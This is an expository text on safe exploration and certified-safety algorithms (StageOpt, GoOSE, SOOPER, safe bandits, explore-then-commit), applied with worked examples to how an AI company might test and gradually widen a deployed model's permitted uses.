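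*μ*(*s*) + √*α*·*σ*(*s*) if *s* is outside the certified set, and
*μ*(*s*) − √*α*·*σ*(*s*) if *s* is inside it,

where *μ* and *σ* describe the estimate of the reward and *α* sets the width of the band. Uncertified places thus get the highest credible reward and certified places the lowest. If the best plan still keeps the rover inside the certified set, wherever in the set it starts, expansion stops. Nothing outside could be worth the trip.

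The real rover never follows the optimistic plan out of the certified set. The test cannot add places to that set and can only end the first stage sooner, so the safety guarantee still holds. The reward is also still guaranteed to be nearly optimal, although the permitted shortfall is larger if expansion stops after fewer steps.

Expansion can still take a long time under the strict version of the test, because the test treats every place that might be safe as safe. A distant spot with a high possible reward keeps expansion going even if it has only a 5% chance of being safe. Wachi and Sui's practical version multiplies the value of going to each place by the probability that the place is safe, as if the rover would be stuck forever without reward if the place were unsafe. Expansion then usually ends earlier, but the algorithm no longer guarantees nearly optimal reward, because a spot it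 skipped may have been both safe and the best.

Wachi and Sui tested these rules in a simulation that used a real map of part of Mars. They counted slopes steeper than 25 degrees as unsafe and made up the rewards. The table gives each algorithm's total reward as a share of what a rover could collect if it knew the terrain and the rewards from the start.

| Algorithm | Total reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with the practical early-stopping test | 0.81 |
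| SNO-MDP with the strict early-stopping test | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP, which pursues reward while it explores | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP, which only expands | 0.34 |

No algorithm took an unsafe action. The expand-first order did worse than the interleaved SafeExpOpt-MDP without early stopping and much better with it, so the stopping rule mattered more than the order on this map. In a separate test on random terrain, SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes ended up in a mediocre area because it had not expanded far enough, while SNO-MDP reached the best reward after switching to its second stage.

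### A faster algorithm with a more cautious first stage

CoLSAFE-MDP, an algorithm that Murali and colleagues published in 2026, has the same two phases. It replaces the Gaussian process with an average of nearby measurements, because the computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, while the time to update the average stays constant.

Its first phase continues until the confidence interval is narrow enough everywhere in the certified set, not just at the expanders. The interval cannot shrink below a certain width, because an average over neighbouring places is slightly wrong for any one of them, and more data cannot remove that error. In the reported tests the error could be as large as 0.08 on either side, so the first phase would never end if a user demanded a tighter estimate.

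Murali and colleagues compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP, including the strict early-stopping test, on another patch of Mars. CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP, and its learned plan earned a mean reward of 0.981, compared with 0.567. It had no safety violations, while SNO-MDP had one during expansion.

The comparison has weaknesses. Murali and colleagues report 1,979 certified states for CoLSAFE-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP, but the map was a 40-by-40 grid with only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe. The larger figure therefore cannot be a count of different safe cells, so it is doubtful that CoLSAFE-MDP found nearly three times as many. Murali and colleagues also had to change SNO-MDP's settings to reproduce its earlier results, so its poor reward may come from those settings and not from stopping too early.

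CoLSAFE-MDP needs more trials than SNO-MDP because it expands more cautiously. Running more trials to save computation makes sense for a rover with a weak computer, but not for an AI developer, who usually has plenty of computing power for statistics and finds each trial expensive, especially if people must watch an overnight run.

### When usefulness gives no hints

Expanding first has a clearer advantage when the reward gives no guidance until someone finds it. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) studies this for systems that learn a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. For a fixed number of episodes, its algorithm tries the policies that will teach it most about how the system behaves, choosing only from those that would be safe under every model that fits the data so far. It then pursues reward, still within the safe policies. The paper proves that, under assumptions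 similar to StageOpt's, every episode is safe with high probability and the final policy is nearly the best within reach.

In the next experiments, simulated robots had three navigation tasks in which they earned nothing until they reached their goal. ActSafe did far better than an algorithm that pursued reward from the start, and it broke the safety limit only once, in one task. In a similar test, swinging up a pole on a cart, it also beat an algorithm that mixed reward with a bonus for exploring. An AI product has the same problem when no customer has asked for its most valuable use, because tuning the existing uses will not reveal it.

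On ordinary tasks, ActSafe earned slightly less reward than the best competing method but had far fewer safety violations. For complex tasks such as steering by camera, it needed a warm-up of 200,000 steps during which unsafe behaviour carried no penalty. The ActSafe paper compares this to collecting data under supervision in a controlled setting. The warm-up produced less than 5% of all the data, but the safety record begins only after it. An AI developer could run an equivalent warm-up in a sealed-off test environment, but not with customers.

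### A written rule for AI deployers

A company cannot use StageOpt's theorem to calculate how many tests its model needs, and for many changes of task or tools it has no *L* to put into the formula. It can still borrow the practice of writing down, before testing starts, when it will stop widening the limits, so that the decision isn't left to whoever is most impatient or most worried on the day.

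The *ε* rule applies almost directly to settings with a numerical scale. The coding company might stop testing longer runs when further trials could add less than half an hour to the limit. This is better than waiting for a plateau, but it requires valid confidence bounds, which a dashboard showing only average test scores does not provide.

Wachi and Sui's test needs more adaptation. A rover can be in only one place at a time, so an uncertified place improves its result only by beating the best certified one. A company can sell several uses at once, and each new one could add revenue, so a company that kept testing while any improvement was possible would hardly ever stop. It should instead ask whether a new use could repay the cost of testing it.

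Suppose that testing a use costs $150,000 and that the company will replace the model in six months. Database access could bring in at most $20,000 a month, or $120,000 in all, so the company leaves it closed without testing. Overnight repair could bring in as much as $60,000 a month, or $360,000 in all, so under the strict test the company continues. If the company thinks that overnight repair has only a 30% chance of passing, the expected revenue is at most $108,000, and under the practical version the company stops. It saves the cost of the tests but may give up its best product because it guessed wrong about the chance of passing.

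Both versions depend on a credible upper bound on the value of an untried use. A Gaussian process supplies one from its assumptions about how much the reward varies, but a sales forecast has no comparable basis. When the possible value is very uncertain, a small trial within the current safe limits can reduce the uncertainty. For example, the company could ask customers to queue jobs for the night and have programmers approve each step in the morning. This would show how much customers want overnight repair without letting the model run unattended.

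The rule also needs a cap, like the 80 trials in the StageOpt tests, because testing may never reach the chosen tolerance. What happens at the cap matters more than the number. In all of these algorithms, the end of expansion does not open a setting that is still uncertified. It stays closed unless later evidence certifies it. A company that runs out of time and opens the remaining uses anyway has abandoned the method, however much testing it did before. The coding company's rule could read:

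We stop testing longer runs when more trials could add less than half an hour to the limit, or after six months. We test another use only if its highest credible revenue exceeds the cost of the tests. Any use without a certificate on the closing date stays closed until we start a new round of testing.

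## Widening the limits only where usefulness calls for it

A stopping rule limits how long an expand-first company tests, but not what it tests, so the company may spend weeks showing that its model can safely do things no customer would pay for. Other algorithms use the usefulness data collected so far to choose the next safety test.

### SafeOpt's two lists

SafeOpt, StageOpt's predecessor, always tries the most uncertain setting on either of its two lists, the expanders and the *possible maximizers*. A certified setting *x* is a possible maximizer if

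*u*(*x*) ≥ the highest *l*(*x*′) of any certified *x*′,

where *u* and *l* are now the bounds on usefulness. Suppose the coding company believes that two-hour runs would earn between $30,000 and $50,000 a month. One-hour runs would earn at most $25,000, so they cannot be the best and drop off the list. Five-hour runs, at anywhere from $20,000 to $60,000, stay on it. SafeOpt can stop once no confidence interval on either list is wider than the tolerance *ε*.

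A simpler rule would be to try the most promising certified setting every time. Sui and colleagues tested that rule, which they called SAFE-UCB, on 100 random functions with 100 safe seeds each. On average it ended up further from the best reachable setting than SafeOpt did. It sometimes got stuck because it neglected settings at the edge of the certified set that were barely safe and not very useful, but that would have opened the way to better ones. (In that paper a single score measured both usefulness and safety. One of its examples was film recommendation, where a suggestion counts as unsafe if the viewer dislikes it.)

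The coding company could get stuck in the same way. Three-hour runs might sell best among the certified lengths, while 5.5-hour runs use more computing time and still finish few large jobs. If the company kept working on its best seller, it would never find out that an eight-hour run completes a whole night's repairs. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that a search for the best setting inside the certified set widens the limits only while that setting might lie near the edge. After that, expansion effectively stops, even if a better setting lies outside.

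### Which order SafeOpt follows

Published descriptions of SafeOpt differ on whether it expands the safe limits before optimizing. Sui and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it interleaves expansion and optimization. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) lists it among methods that expand first, and describes those methods as starting with trials that ignore reward.

The selection rule shows that SafeOpt is interleaved, with no switch from one stage to another. SafeOpt considers both lists for every trial, including the first, and updates both after each measurement. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the rule the same way.

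SafeOpt's early trials measure usefulness, even though they can make it look like an expand-first algorithm. The most uncertain settings usually lie on the edge of the certified set, as *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) points out, and trials there tend to widen it. In that paper's example, these trials ruled out some possible maximizers before expansion ended.

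Wendl and colleagues do have a point about the amount of testing. SafeOpt lists its expanders without considering usefulness, so the list includes settings that could only show that useless settings are safe, and SafeOpt has to measure those too before it finishes. Although it interleaves safety testing with optimization, it may do as much safety testing as StageOpt.

### GoOSE step by step

In 2019, Turchetta and colleagues published a goal-directed algorithm called GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration). It is an add-on for an ordinary optimizer that doesn't account for safety.

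GoOSE keeps two estimates of the safe region. The *pessimistic safe set* is the certified safe set. The *optimistic safe set* contains every setting that might still earn a certificate if the scores are as high as the data allow. A setting *x*′ belongs to the optimistic set if some *x* already in it satisfies

*u*(*x*) − *L*·*d*(*x*, *x*′) − *ε* ≥ *h*,

where *u* is again the upper bound on safety. The tolerance *ε* is there because noisy measurements never reveal a score exactly. As measurements come in, the pessimistic set grows and the optimistic set shrinks. For a rover, both sets also leave out places that it could not safely reach and return from.

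The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. The optimizer proposes the setting it would most like to try, choosing from the optimistic set.
2. If the proposal is in the pessimistic set, the optimizer tries it and measures its usefulness.
3. If not, GoOSE measures safety at a certified setting that could help to certify the proposal, and updates both sets.
4. GoOSE goes on measuring until the proposal either enters the pessimistic set, and the optimizer can use it, or drops out of the optimistic set. In that case GoOSE strikes it out and the optimizer proposes something else.

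To choose a measurement, GoOSE ranks the uncertified settings by how directly they lead to the proposal. It finds the highest-ranked settings that a single good result could certify, then tries the most uncertain certified setting that could produce such a result.

Suppose customers ask the coding company for eight-hour runs. The company considers run lengths in half-hour steps and sets *ε* at 0.1. The safety score for 5.5-hour runs has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 0.8. Eight-hour runs are 2.5 hours longer, so their score could be 0.5 lower. The lower bound is too low to certify them, but the upper bound leaves 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the request stays open. The company now tests 5.5-hour runs. More three-hour trials would not directly help, because even the best credible score there, 0.9, could not certify a run five hours longer. If the tests raise the lower bound at 5.5 hours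 to 0.5, the rule certifies eight-hour runs and the company can start selling them.

If the bounds come out at 0.3 and 0.38 instead, the limit moves to seven hours and the company tests there next. If it finds bounds of 0.02 and 0.1, the upper bound minus the tolerance is zero, which isn't enough to keep even 7.5 hours open, so the company drops the eight-hour request. Either way, it has not tested database access, because nobody asked for it.

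A setting is struck out when no measurement within reach could certify it as safe, so a struck-out setting may still be safe. An eight-hour run, for example, might be safe but separated from the certified settings by unsafe ones, and customer demand doesn't help the company get past those.

### Why the worst-case guarantee survives

Directing the tests does not weaken the safety guarantee, even if GoOSE ranks its targets badly. GoOSE tries only certified settings, and the proof that they are safe does not depend on which of them it picks.

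A bad ranking can waste only a limited number of tests. GoOSE never measures a setting whose safety estimate is already accurate to within *ε*, so it cannot test the same few settings forever. The theorem caps the number of safety measurements with a formula much like StageOpt's. GoOSE needs that many only if the optimizer keeps proposing settings throughout the region. If every target has the same priority, GoOSE chooses its measurements the same way as the earlier full-expansion algorithm.

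GoOSE also keeps good options open to the optimizer, because with high probability it rules out a setting only if full expansion to the same tolerance could not have certified it as safe. Turchetta and colleagues conclude that the optimizer ends up using the same settings as it would if it had known the safe region from the start, provided that it always makes the same proposal from the same data. If its average loss would have shrunk towards zero with that knowledge, it therefore still does, not counting the safety measurements.

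### How much testing a goal saves

Turchetta and colleagues generated 800 square grid worlds, with sides of 20 to 90 cells, and gave a simulated rover a destination in each. SafeMDP, the algorithm that only expands, needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE to find a first safe path. The researchers then planned 64 trips on maps of 16 real sites on Mars, with the slope limit again at 25 degrees. The table gives the results as a share of what SafeMDP needed. SafeExpOpt-MDP is the algorithm that pursues reward while it explores.

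| Algorithm | Measurements before the first path | Travel cost of exploring | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

GoOSE used the fewest measurements but needed about 18 times as much travel as SafeExpOpt-MDP, which is designed to keep travel short but isn't guaranteed to find a path. That much travel could make GoOSE a poor choice for a rover with a small battery. AI developers don't have to travel between tests, so the number of tests matters more to them.

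These figures probably overstate what a company would save. SafeMDP cannot use a destination, while GoOSE received a fixed and correct one. The comparison therefore measures the value of knowing exactly where to go, but a company has only a rough idea of which use will be the most valuable.

The optimization tests favoured GoOSE more directly. On 40 one-dimensional and 10 two-dimensional random functions, its average regret fell faster than SafeOpt's or StageOpt's. But Turchetta and colleagues had set usefulness equal to safety, so usefulness was at its lowest permitted value at the edge of the safe region, where safety is at its threshold. SafeOpt and StageOpt run trials at the edge to expand the region, and the test design made those trials wasteful.

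In AI products, however, longer runs and wider permissions are often more useful partly for the same reasons that they are more dangerous. The best setting may therefore lie at the edge of the safe limits, and a company that widens them only where usefulness calls for it would still have to test there. The GoOSE tests also fixed *β* at 3 and certified settings without using *L*, so they did not check the theorem, and neither did the StageOpt tests.

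Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, apply SafeOpt's test for possible maximizers to uncertified settings as well, to list every setting that might be both safe and the best. Their algorithms then try the certified setting that will most reduce the uncertainty about that list, even if that setting isn't on it. In two synthetic tasks and in tuning a quadcopter's controller, the algorithms matched or beat the best competing methods. A method that only expanded fell behind in the two-dimensional task. These results are further evidence for directing the tests at targets, but Hübotter and colleagues attribute part of their advantage over SafeOpt to less conservative expansion, which is unrelated to having a goal.

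### SOOPER: learning about safety on the job

GoOSE measures safety separately from its attempts at the task. SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) is a reinforcement learning method that Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026. It learns about safety and the task from the same runs. It starts with a *fallback policy*, a conservative way of acting that is safe but not very good. Engineers can train this policy in a simulator or from old data. To count as safe, a policy must keep the expected total harm in an episode within a budget *d*.

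Before each action, SOOPER adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if the robot took the action and then used the fallback. If the sum is below the budget *d*, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback for the rest of the episode. For example, if the budget is 10 and the harm so far is 4, the robot continues if the estimate is 5 but falls back if it is 7. The full formula also gives less weight to later harm. The robot can therefore enter situations that the fallback alone would have avoided, as long as the fallback could still take over within the budget.

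SOOPER plans these runs in a learned simulation, where mistakes do no harm. The simulation ends a run wherever the real robot would have to fall back, and credits it with a low estimate of what the fallback would earn from there. This teaches the new policy to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely earn more without it. At each step the policy earns

reward + (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂)·*σ*,

where *σ* is the uncertainty of the learned model, *λ*₁ is the weight on exploring for reward and *λ*₂ the weight on expanding the safe region. Both weights multiply the same quantity, so one policy can pursue reward, exploration and expansion together.

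This bonus makes SOOPER less strictly goal-directed than GoOSE, since it can draw the robot to poorly understood places even where the predicted reward is low. Wendl and colleagues intend this, because the best policy may not at first be among those SOOPER can show to be safe.

Their main theoretical result is a bound on cumulative regret. After *N* episodes, the total reward lost is at most of the order of

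*Γ*^(7/2) · √*N*,

where *Γ* is the most information that the episodes could give about the system. If *Γ* stayed constant, four times as many episodes would only double the bound on the total loss, which halves the loss per episode. *Γ* actually grows with *N*, and the bound shows that the average loss shrinks to zero only if *Γ* grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of *N*. That is a reasonable assumption for very smooth systems but not for all.

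### Two objections to expanding first

Wendl and colleagues object that an expand-first learner must begin by training a policy just for exploring, which wastes computing time and trials on something unrelated to the task. They also object that the theory behind such methods covers only simple regret, so the learner may perform arbitrarily badly until expansion ends.

The complaint about waste is fair when the reward gives some guidance from the start, but weaker when it gives none, as in ActSafe's navigation tests. The complaint about regret applies to ActSafe, but not to every method that explores before it optimizes. Amani and colleagues bounded cumulative regret for SGP-UCB, which has a separate exploration stage. A stage of fixed length can cause only a limited loss.

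SOOPER's experiments show that the method works, but they don't settle whether to expand the limits first, because none of the three competing algorithms does so. In five simulated tasks, the fallback came from a simulator whose physics differed from the task's. SOOPER stayed within its safety limit throughout training on all five, and no other algorithm that stayed safe clearly beat it on any. It also outperformed all three competitors when Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback on two million recorded steps of a navigation task.

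The last experiment used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback's reward while staying within the safety limit.

### What the fallback has to do

The fallback must stay within the budget in every world that fits the initial data, not only in the most likely one. The theorem also requires that, from any state, the fallback causes no more expected harm than the best safe policy would. This is a stronger assumption than StageOpt's safe seed, which is a setting that is safe from beginning to end, because SOOPER's fallback must provide a safe way out of any situation a less cautious policy has led to.

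For a coding assistant, the obvious fallback is to stop and wait for a programmer. That is safe if the assistant is editing a copy of the code. But if it is partway through moving customer records between databases, stopping could leave the records in a worse state than finishing would. The company would need a different fallback for that case, such as undoing the move, and would have to test it from many different points in the move.

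SOOPER's guarantee also covers expected harm, not the harm in any one run. With a budget of 10, a policy that does no harm in 999 runs and 5,000 units of harm in the thousandth averages 5, so it passes. A company could accept such a limit for broken test suites but not for leaked customer records. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits on particular states to future work.

### When customers choose the next test

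A company can follow GoOSE's steps with customer demand in place of the optimizer. It starts with the use customers want most among those it doesn't yet allow. It runs whichever test within the current limits would reveal most about that use's safety, and keeps testing until it can allow the use or rule it out. Then it moves on to the next request.

Suppose there are 20 closed uses, each costing $150,000 to test, and customers ask for four of them. Testing all 20 would cost $3 million, while testing only those four would cost $600,000. The saving shrinks if the requested uses fail their tests and customers ask for others. In the worst case, the company tests all 20 anyway, which GoOSE's theorem allows.

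Demand is a worse guide than GoOSE's optimizer, which can treat untried settings as promising. Usage records cover only the uses already allowed, and customers mostly ask for more of what they know. A company that relies on these records alone repeats SAFE-UCB's mistake. It could instead apply the idea behind SOOPER's bonus and reserve perhaps a tenth of its testing budget for the uses it understands least, even if no one has asked for them.

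The more serious problem is that the company learns little or nothing about the safety of uses that nobody has requested. This is harmless for a rover, because GoOSE never sends it onto an uncertified slope, but an AI developer has less control over how its model is used. A customer might paste a database password into a prompt even though the company never offered database access, and the company would have no evidence about what the model does next.

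Goal-directed expansion is safe only if the company can block untested uses, for example by cutting off the model's connections to outside databases. Leaving a use out of the product description isn't enough. If the company cannot block a use, it should test that use even if no customer has asked for it, because the use is in effect already available.

Demand can also change suddenly. If a competitor launches database access, hundreds of customers may request it in the same week. An expand-first company might already know whether it can offer that access safely, while a goal-directed one would have to start testing from scratch just when delay would hurt it most.

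## What each order costs in time and lost use

Suppose the best safe range of uses yields 20 units of usefulness a week. One company tests for 16 weeks, getting nothing, and then gets 20 a week. Its rival starts selling at once, gets 15 a week and never finds anything better. Compared with making the best safe choice from the start, after a year the first company has lost 16 × 20 = 320 units and the rival has lost 52 × 5 = 260. The rival has lower cumulative regret, but the first company has lower simple regret because it is getting more each week by the end of the year.

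The first company's loss stops growing at 320, while the rival's grows by 5 a week and passes 320 after 64 weeks. From then on, testing first has both lower cumulative regret and lower simple regret. A company that replaces its model after six months won't reach that point, so it should look at cumulative regret. Simple regret suits a choice that a company makes once and keeps for years, or a trial period in which nobody depends on the product.

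### The price of committing once

Researchers have measured the loss from a separate testing phase most exactly in the multi-armed bandit, a problem with no safety limits. A learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know, and sees a result only for the option it chose. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) uses the example of a company choosing between two website layouts over a month. The company can follow an explore-then-commit strategy, showing both layouts equally often until it is confident which is better and then using only that one. Or it can keep adjusting its choice with each visitor for the whole month.

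Suppose the two average rewards differ by an amount Δ that the company doesn't know, and the noise in each result has a standard deviation of 1. Over a large number *T* of visitors, the best explore-then-commit strategy loses about 4·log(*T*)/Δ, and the best fully sequential method loses about 2·log(*T*)/Δ, where log is the natural logarithm. With Δ = 0.1 and *T* = 10,000, these terms are about 368 and 184.

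A rough calculation explains the factor of two. To keep the chance of a wrong choice near 1/*T*, Δ must be at least √(2·*v*·log *T*), where *v* is the variance of the company's estimate of the difference. If the company shows each layout *n* times, both averages are noisy and *v* is 2/*n*, so it needs *n* = 4·log(*T*)/Δ². A sequential method shows the better layout to most visitors and soon knows its average almost exactly. Only the other average is noisy, so *v* is 1/*n* and half as many showings of the worse layout are enough. Each of those showings loses Δ on average, so the total loss is also halved.

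The rule for when to end the test can matter more than whether testing is separate from use. The table gives the long-run loss as a multiple of log(*T*)/Δ.

| Strategy | Δ known | Δ unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a fixed time, then commit | 4 | no sensible length to fix |
| Test until the evidence is sufficient, then commit | 1 | 4 |
| Keep adjusting throughout | 1/2 | 2 |

When the company knows Δ, a good stopping rule cuts the loss to a quarter, and giving up the separate phases only halves what remains. Early stopping made a similarly large difference in Wachi and Sui's Mars simulations.

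The figures of 368 and 184 are more useful as a ratio than as forecasts, because they describe what happens as *T* grows without limit. The tightest bound that Garivier and colleagues prove for explore-then-commit at 10,000 visitors is about 3,200, which is too loose to be useful because showing everyone the worse layout would lose only 1,000. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, compared such long-run limits with the results of standard algorithms on published data, including movie ratings. The algorithms that are optimal in the long run lost less than the limit at every horizon tested.

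Testing first also looks better over short periods. In simulations by Garivier and colleagues, explore-then-commit did very well at first and fell behind only when *T*·Δ² was much larger than 10. With Δ = 0.1, *T*·Δ² reaches 10 at 1,000 visitors. So a company with few observations, or with options that hardly differ, loses little by testing first.

The relative penalty can shrink as the number of options grows. If one option is best and the other *K* − 1 are all worse by the same amount, a good explore-then-commit strategy loses at most 1 + 1/√(*K* − 1) times the minimum loss in the long run. That is twice the minimum for two options, 1.5 times for five and 1.33 times for ten. Garivier and colleagues conjecture that the loss stays close to twice the minimum when two options are far ahead of the rest.

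This analysis does not account for safety. The company may show either layout to its first visitor, so its tests never make a previously forbidden option available. The factor of two comes from separating testing from use, and certification adds a further loss.

### Deciding in batches

Few organizations can reconsider a release after every user. A safety board may meet once a quarter, and a clinical trial may take months to produce a result. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Double Explore-then-Commit*, show that a few more phases are enough to remove the penalty. Their strategy has four stages:

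1. Try both options equally often for a short time.
2. Use the one that looks better for a long time, up to a checkpoint.
3. Go back to the other option and try it until the evidence settles which is better.
4. Use the winner for the rest of the period.

By the third stage, the learner's estimate of the average for the option it has been using is almost exact, so only the neglected option adds noise. This advantage, which fully sequential methods also have, lowers the long-run loss to 2·log(*T*)/Δ. For two options, a version that receives its results in batches achieves this loss with a constant number of batches, while standard sequential methods need a number of updates that grows with *T*.

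An organization that decides quarterly can therefore keep most of the benefit of interleaving by scheduling a time to reconsider the option it passed over. The proof again assumes that both options are safe and that neither changes between stages.

### When some choices are off limits

Safe linear bandits bring back the safety constraint. Each action is a list of numbers, such as the doses of several treatments, and its usefulness and safety are weighted sums of those numbers, with unknown weights. A few tests near a known safe action can therefore provide information about every other action, which is not possible under the Lipschitz rule.

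*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) presents Safe-LUCB, an algorithm that begins with a separate exploration phase. In this phase, it tries random actions from a small region that is safe whatever the weights are. It then chooses the most promising action it can certify as safe, and the certified set keeps growing.

The required length of the first phase depends on the *slack*, the distance between the best safe action and the safety limit. If the slack is positive and known, the first phase has to grow only about as fast as log(*T*)/slack², where *T* is the number of rounds, and total regret grows roughly as √*T*. If the slack is zero or unknown, the proof requires a first phase of order *T*^(2/3), and the bound on regret grows at the same rate. For a million rounds, √*T* is 1,000 and *T*^(2/3) is 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

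Zero slack is realistic for AI products, because their most useful settings are often the riskiest ones permitted. Amani and colleagues also tried a variant that estimates the slack during the first phase and ends that phase sooner when there is some. It reduced regret in a simulation, though they give no separate proof for it. In another simulation, skipping the first phase made regret grow much faster.

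However, their learner is unusual in that it never measures safety and has to infer it from usefulness through a known relationship between the two. A learner that measures safety directly can do without the separate phase. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) presents ROFUL, an algorithm that picks the action that would be best under optimistic estimates of both usefulness and safety. It then scales that action down so that, with high probability, every action it takes is safe. Regret grows roughly as √*T*, even when the best action is at the limit.

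Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, interleave by mixing. When their algorithm explores, it plays

(1 − *ρ*) × a safe action + *ρ* × a random action,

with *ρ* small enough that the result stays above the threshold. When it has gathered enough information, and the action that currently looks best is certified, it plays that action instead. At most about √*T* of the rounds go to exploration, and expected regret is at most of the order of √*T*·log(*T*). Each action is safe with a probability that the user sets for that round. (Safety here means that the expected reward stays above a floor, so usefulness and safety are the same score.)

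In the simulation, the known safe action had an expected reward of 2.24 and the floor was 80% of that, which allowed a random share of 22.4%. The algorithm never fell below the floor in 250 runs. A competing algorithm that protected only the running total of rewards fell below it early on but lost less usefulness at the start. The stricter guarantee therefore reduced usefulness, mostly in the early rounds.

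ROFUL and the mixing method both need actions that can be taken in degrees. A company can halve the length of an unattended run, but a job either has a database password or doesn't. If the company gave the password to 22% of jobs, each of those jobs would carry the full risk.

A separate first phase helps when the safe options are disconnected. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car at an intersection, which can safely wait or safely accelerate ahead of the traffic but cannot safely do anything in between. In such cases, a small change in the estimated weights can add a whole group of actions to the certified set or remove one from it. The algorithm therefore takes random actions close to a known safe one until the certified set is stable, and then starts pursuing reward. The first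 phase adds a fixed loss, and regret afterwards grows at nearly the same rate as when the safe options are connected.

Tools that are either on or off are more like the car's choices than like doses, which is one reason to do some testing first. But the proof depends on the weighted-sum model, and nobody has such a model for how safe it is to give an AI a database password.

### Losses that no order avoids

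Part of the cost comes from the starting point. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, bound the regret of their interleaved algorithms by √*T* times a factor of about

1 + (1 − *r*₀)/(*τ* − *c*₀).

Here *r*₀ is the reward of the known safe action, out of a maximum of 1, *c*₀ is its expected harm, and *τ* is the limit on harm. A safe action with a reward of 0.8 and a margin of 0.1 below the limit gives a factor of 3, while one with a reward of 0.5 and a margin of 0.05 gives a factor of 11. A developer whose current product is useful and well inside its limits can therefore experiment with much less loss than one whose product is mediocre and barely acceptable.

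Better algorithms cannot remove this dependence. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) gives a lower bound on the loss of every randomized algorithm in a similar problem, and that bound also grows with the ratio of the usefulness the safe strategy gives up to its safety margin. Slow feedback adds to the loss. *Prudent-Banker* (2026), which requires the learner to stay close to a known baseline's performance, proves that some loss must grow with the square root of the total delay in the results, so four times as much delay doubles that part of the bound.

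In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi's *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* separated the margin of the known safe policy, *m*, from the largest margin that any policy could have, *M*. Earlier work had often treated the two together. The company knows *m* but not *M*. In the paper's problem, usefulness may change arbitrarily between episodes, as customers' wishes might, while the average harm of each action stays fixed.

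A small *m* slows learning because the learner has to use the known policy in more of the episodes in each experiment. Suppose the limit on expected harm is 10, the known policy causes 8, and a new policy might cause as much as 18. The learner can run the new policy in only 20% of episodes, since 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 18 = 10. If the known policy caused only 2, the share could rise to 50%.

Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore looks for a roomier safe policy first. It finds one with a margin of at least *M*/2 in roughly 1/(*m*·*M*) episodes, and then uses that policy as the base for its experiments. Its total regret is of the order of

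√*T*/*M* + 1/(*m*·*M*),

compared with √*T*/*m* for a method that keeps the original base. With *m* = 0.01, *M* = 0.5 and *T* = 10,000, these expressions come to 200 + 200 = 400 and to 10,000. The omitted constants and logarithms make the absolute numbers meaningless, but the comparison shows how much a cramped starting point can cost.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that every safe algorithm must lose about this much in the worst case, whatever order it uses. This is the best theoretical support so far for doing some expansion first, but only for a short phase with a narrow aim, because MA-OPS looks for one policy with room to spare and does not map the whole safe region. As with SOOPER, the limit in MA-OPS applies to expected harm, so some episodes can exceed it.

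### Four uses in one year

None of these bounds gives a deployer a number of weeks. An invented example can, and it can include the time spent on *re-verification*, which means repeating safety tests because the system has changed.

A company has four possible areas of use, worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 units a week. One team tests one area at a time, each test takes four weeks, and all four areas turn out to be safe. The example covers a 52-week year. Unless the company tests all the areas in one block, it starts with the most valuable.

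| Plan | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Test all four areas, then open them | 36 × 20 | 720 |
| Test the best three, then open them | 40 × 19 | 760 |
| Open each area as it passes | 48 × 10 + 44 × 6 + 40 × 3 + 36 × 1 | 900 |
| Open each area as it passes, but retest after every addition | 4 × 10 + 4 × 16 + 4 × 19 + 12 × 20 | 420 |

Stopping at three areas beats testing all four over the year. The fourth area would earn 36 over the rest of the year, but testing it would keep the other three closed for four more weeks, which loses 76. Testing all four would catch up only after 92 weeks. On simple regret, though, stopping at three is the worst plan in the table, because it is the only one that ends the year earning 19 a week instead of 20.

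Opening each area as it passes earns 180 more than testing all four first, with the same tests. All of the gain comes from using the early areas while the team tests the later ones. The gain doesn't depend much on guessing correctly which area is worth most. If the company tested the areas in the worst order, it would still earn 48 × 1 + 44 × 3 + 40 × 6 + 36 × 10 = 780.

The last row of the table covers the case where each addition changes the system so much that the earlier tests no longer count. The company must then close everything and spend four weeks retesting each area that was already open. It retests one area after the second passes, two after the third and three after the fourth. That adds 24 weeks of retesting to the 16 weeks of testing, so all four areas are open together for only the last 12 weeks.

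The company that tests first avoids this by building all its areas into one version and testing that. It loses its advantage if it then tunes the product in a way that invalidates the tests. Retesting three areas would take 12 weeks and reduce its total from 760 to 532 (28 × 19).

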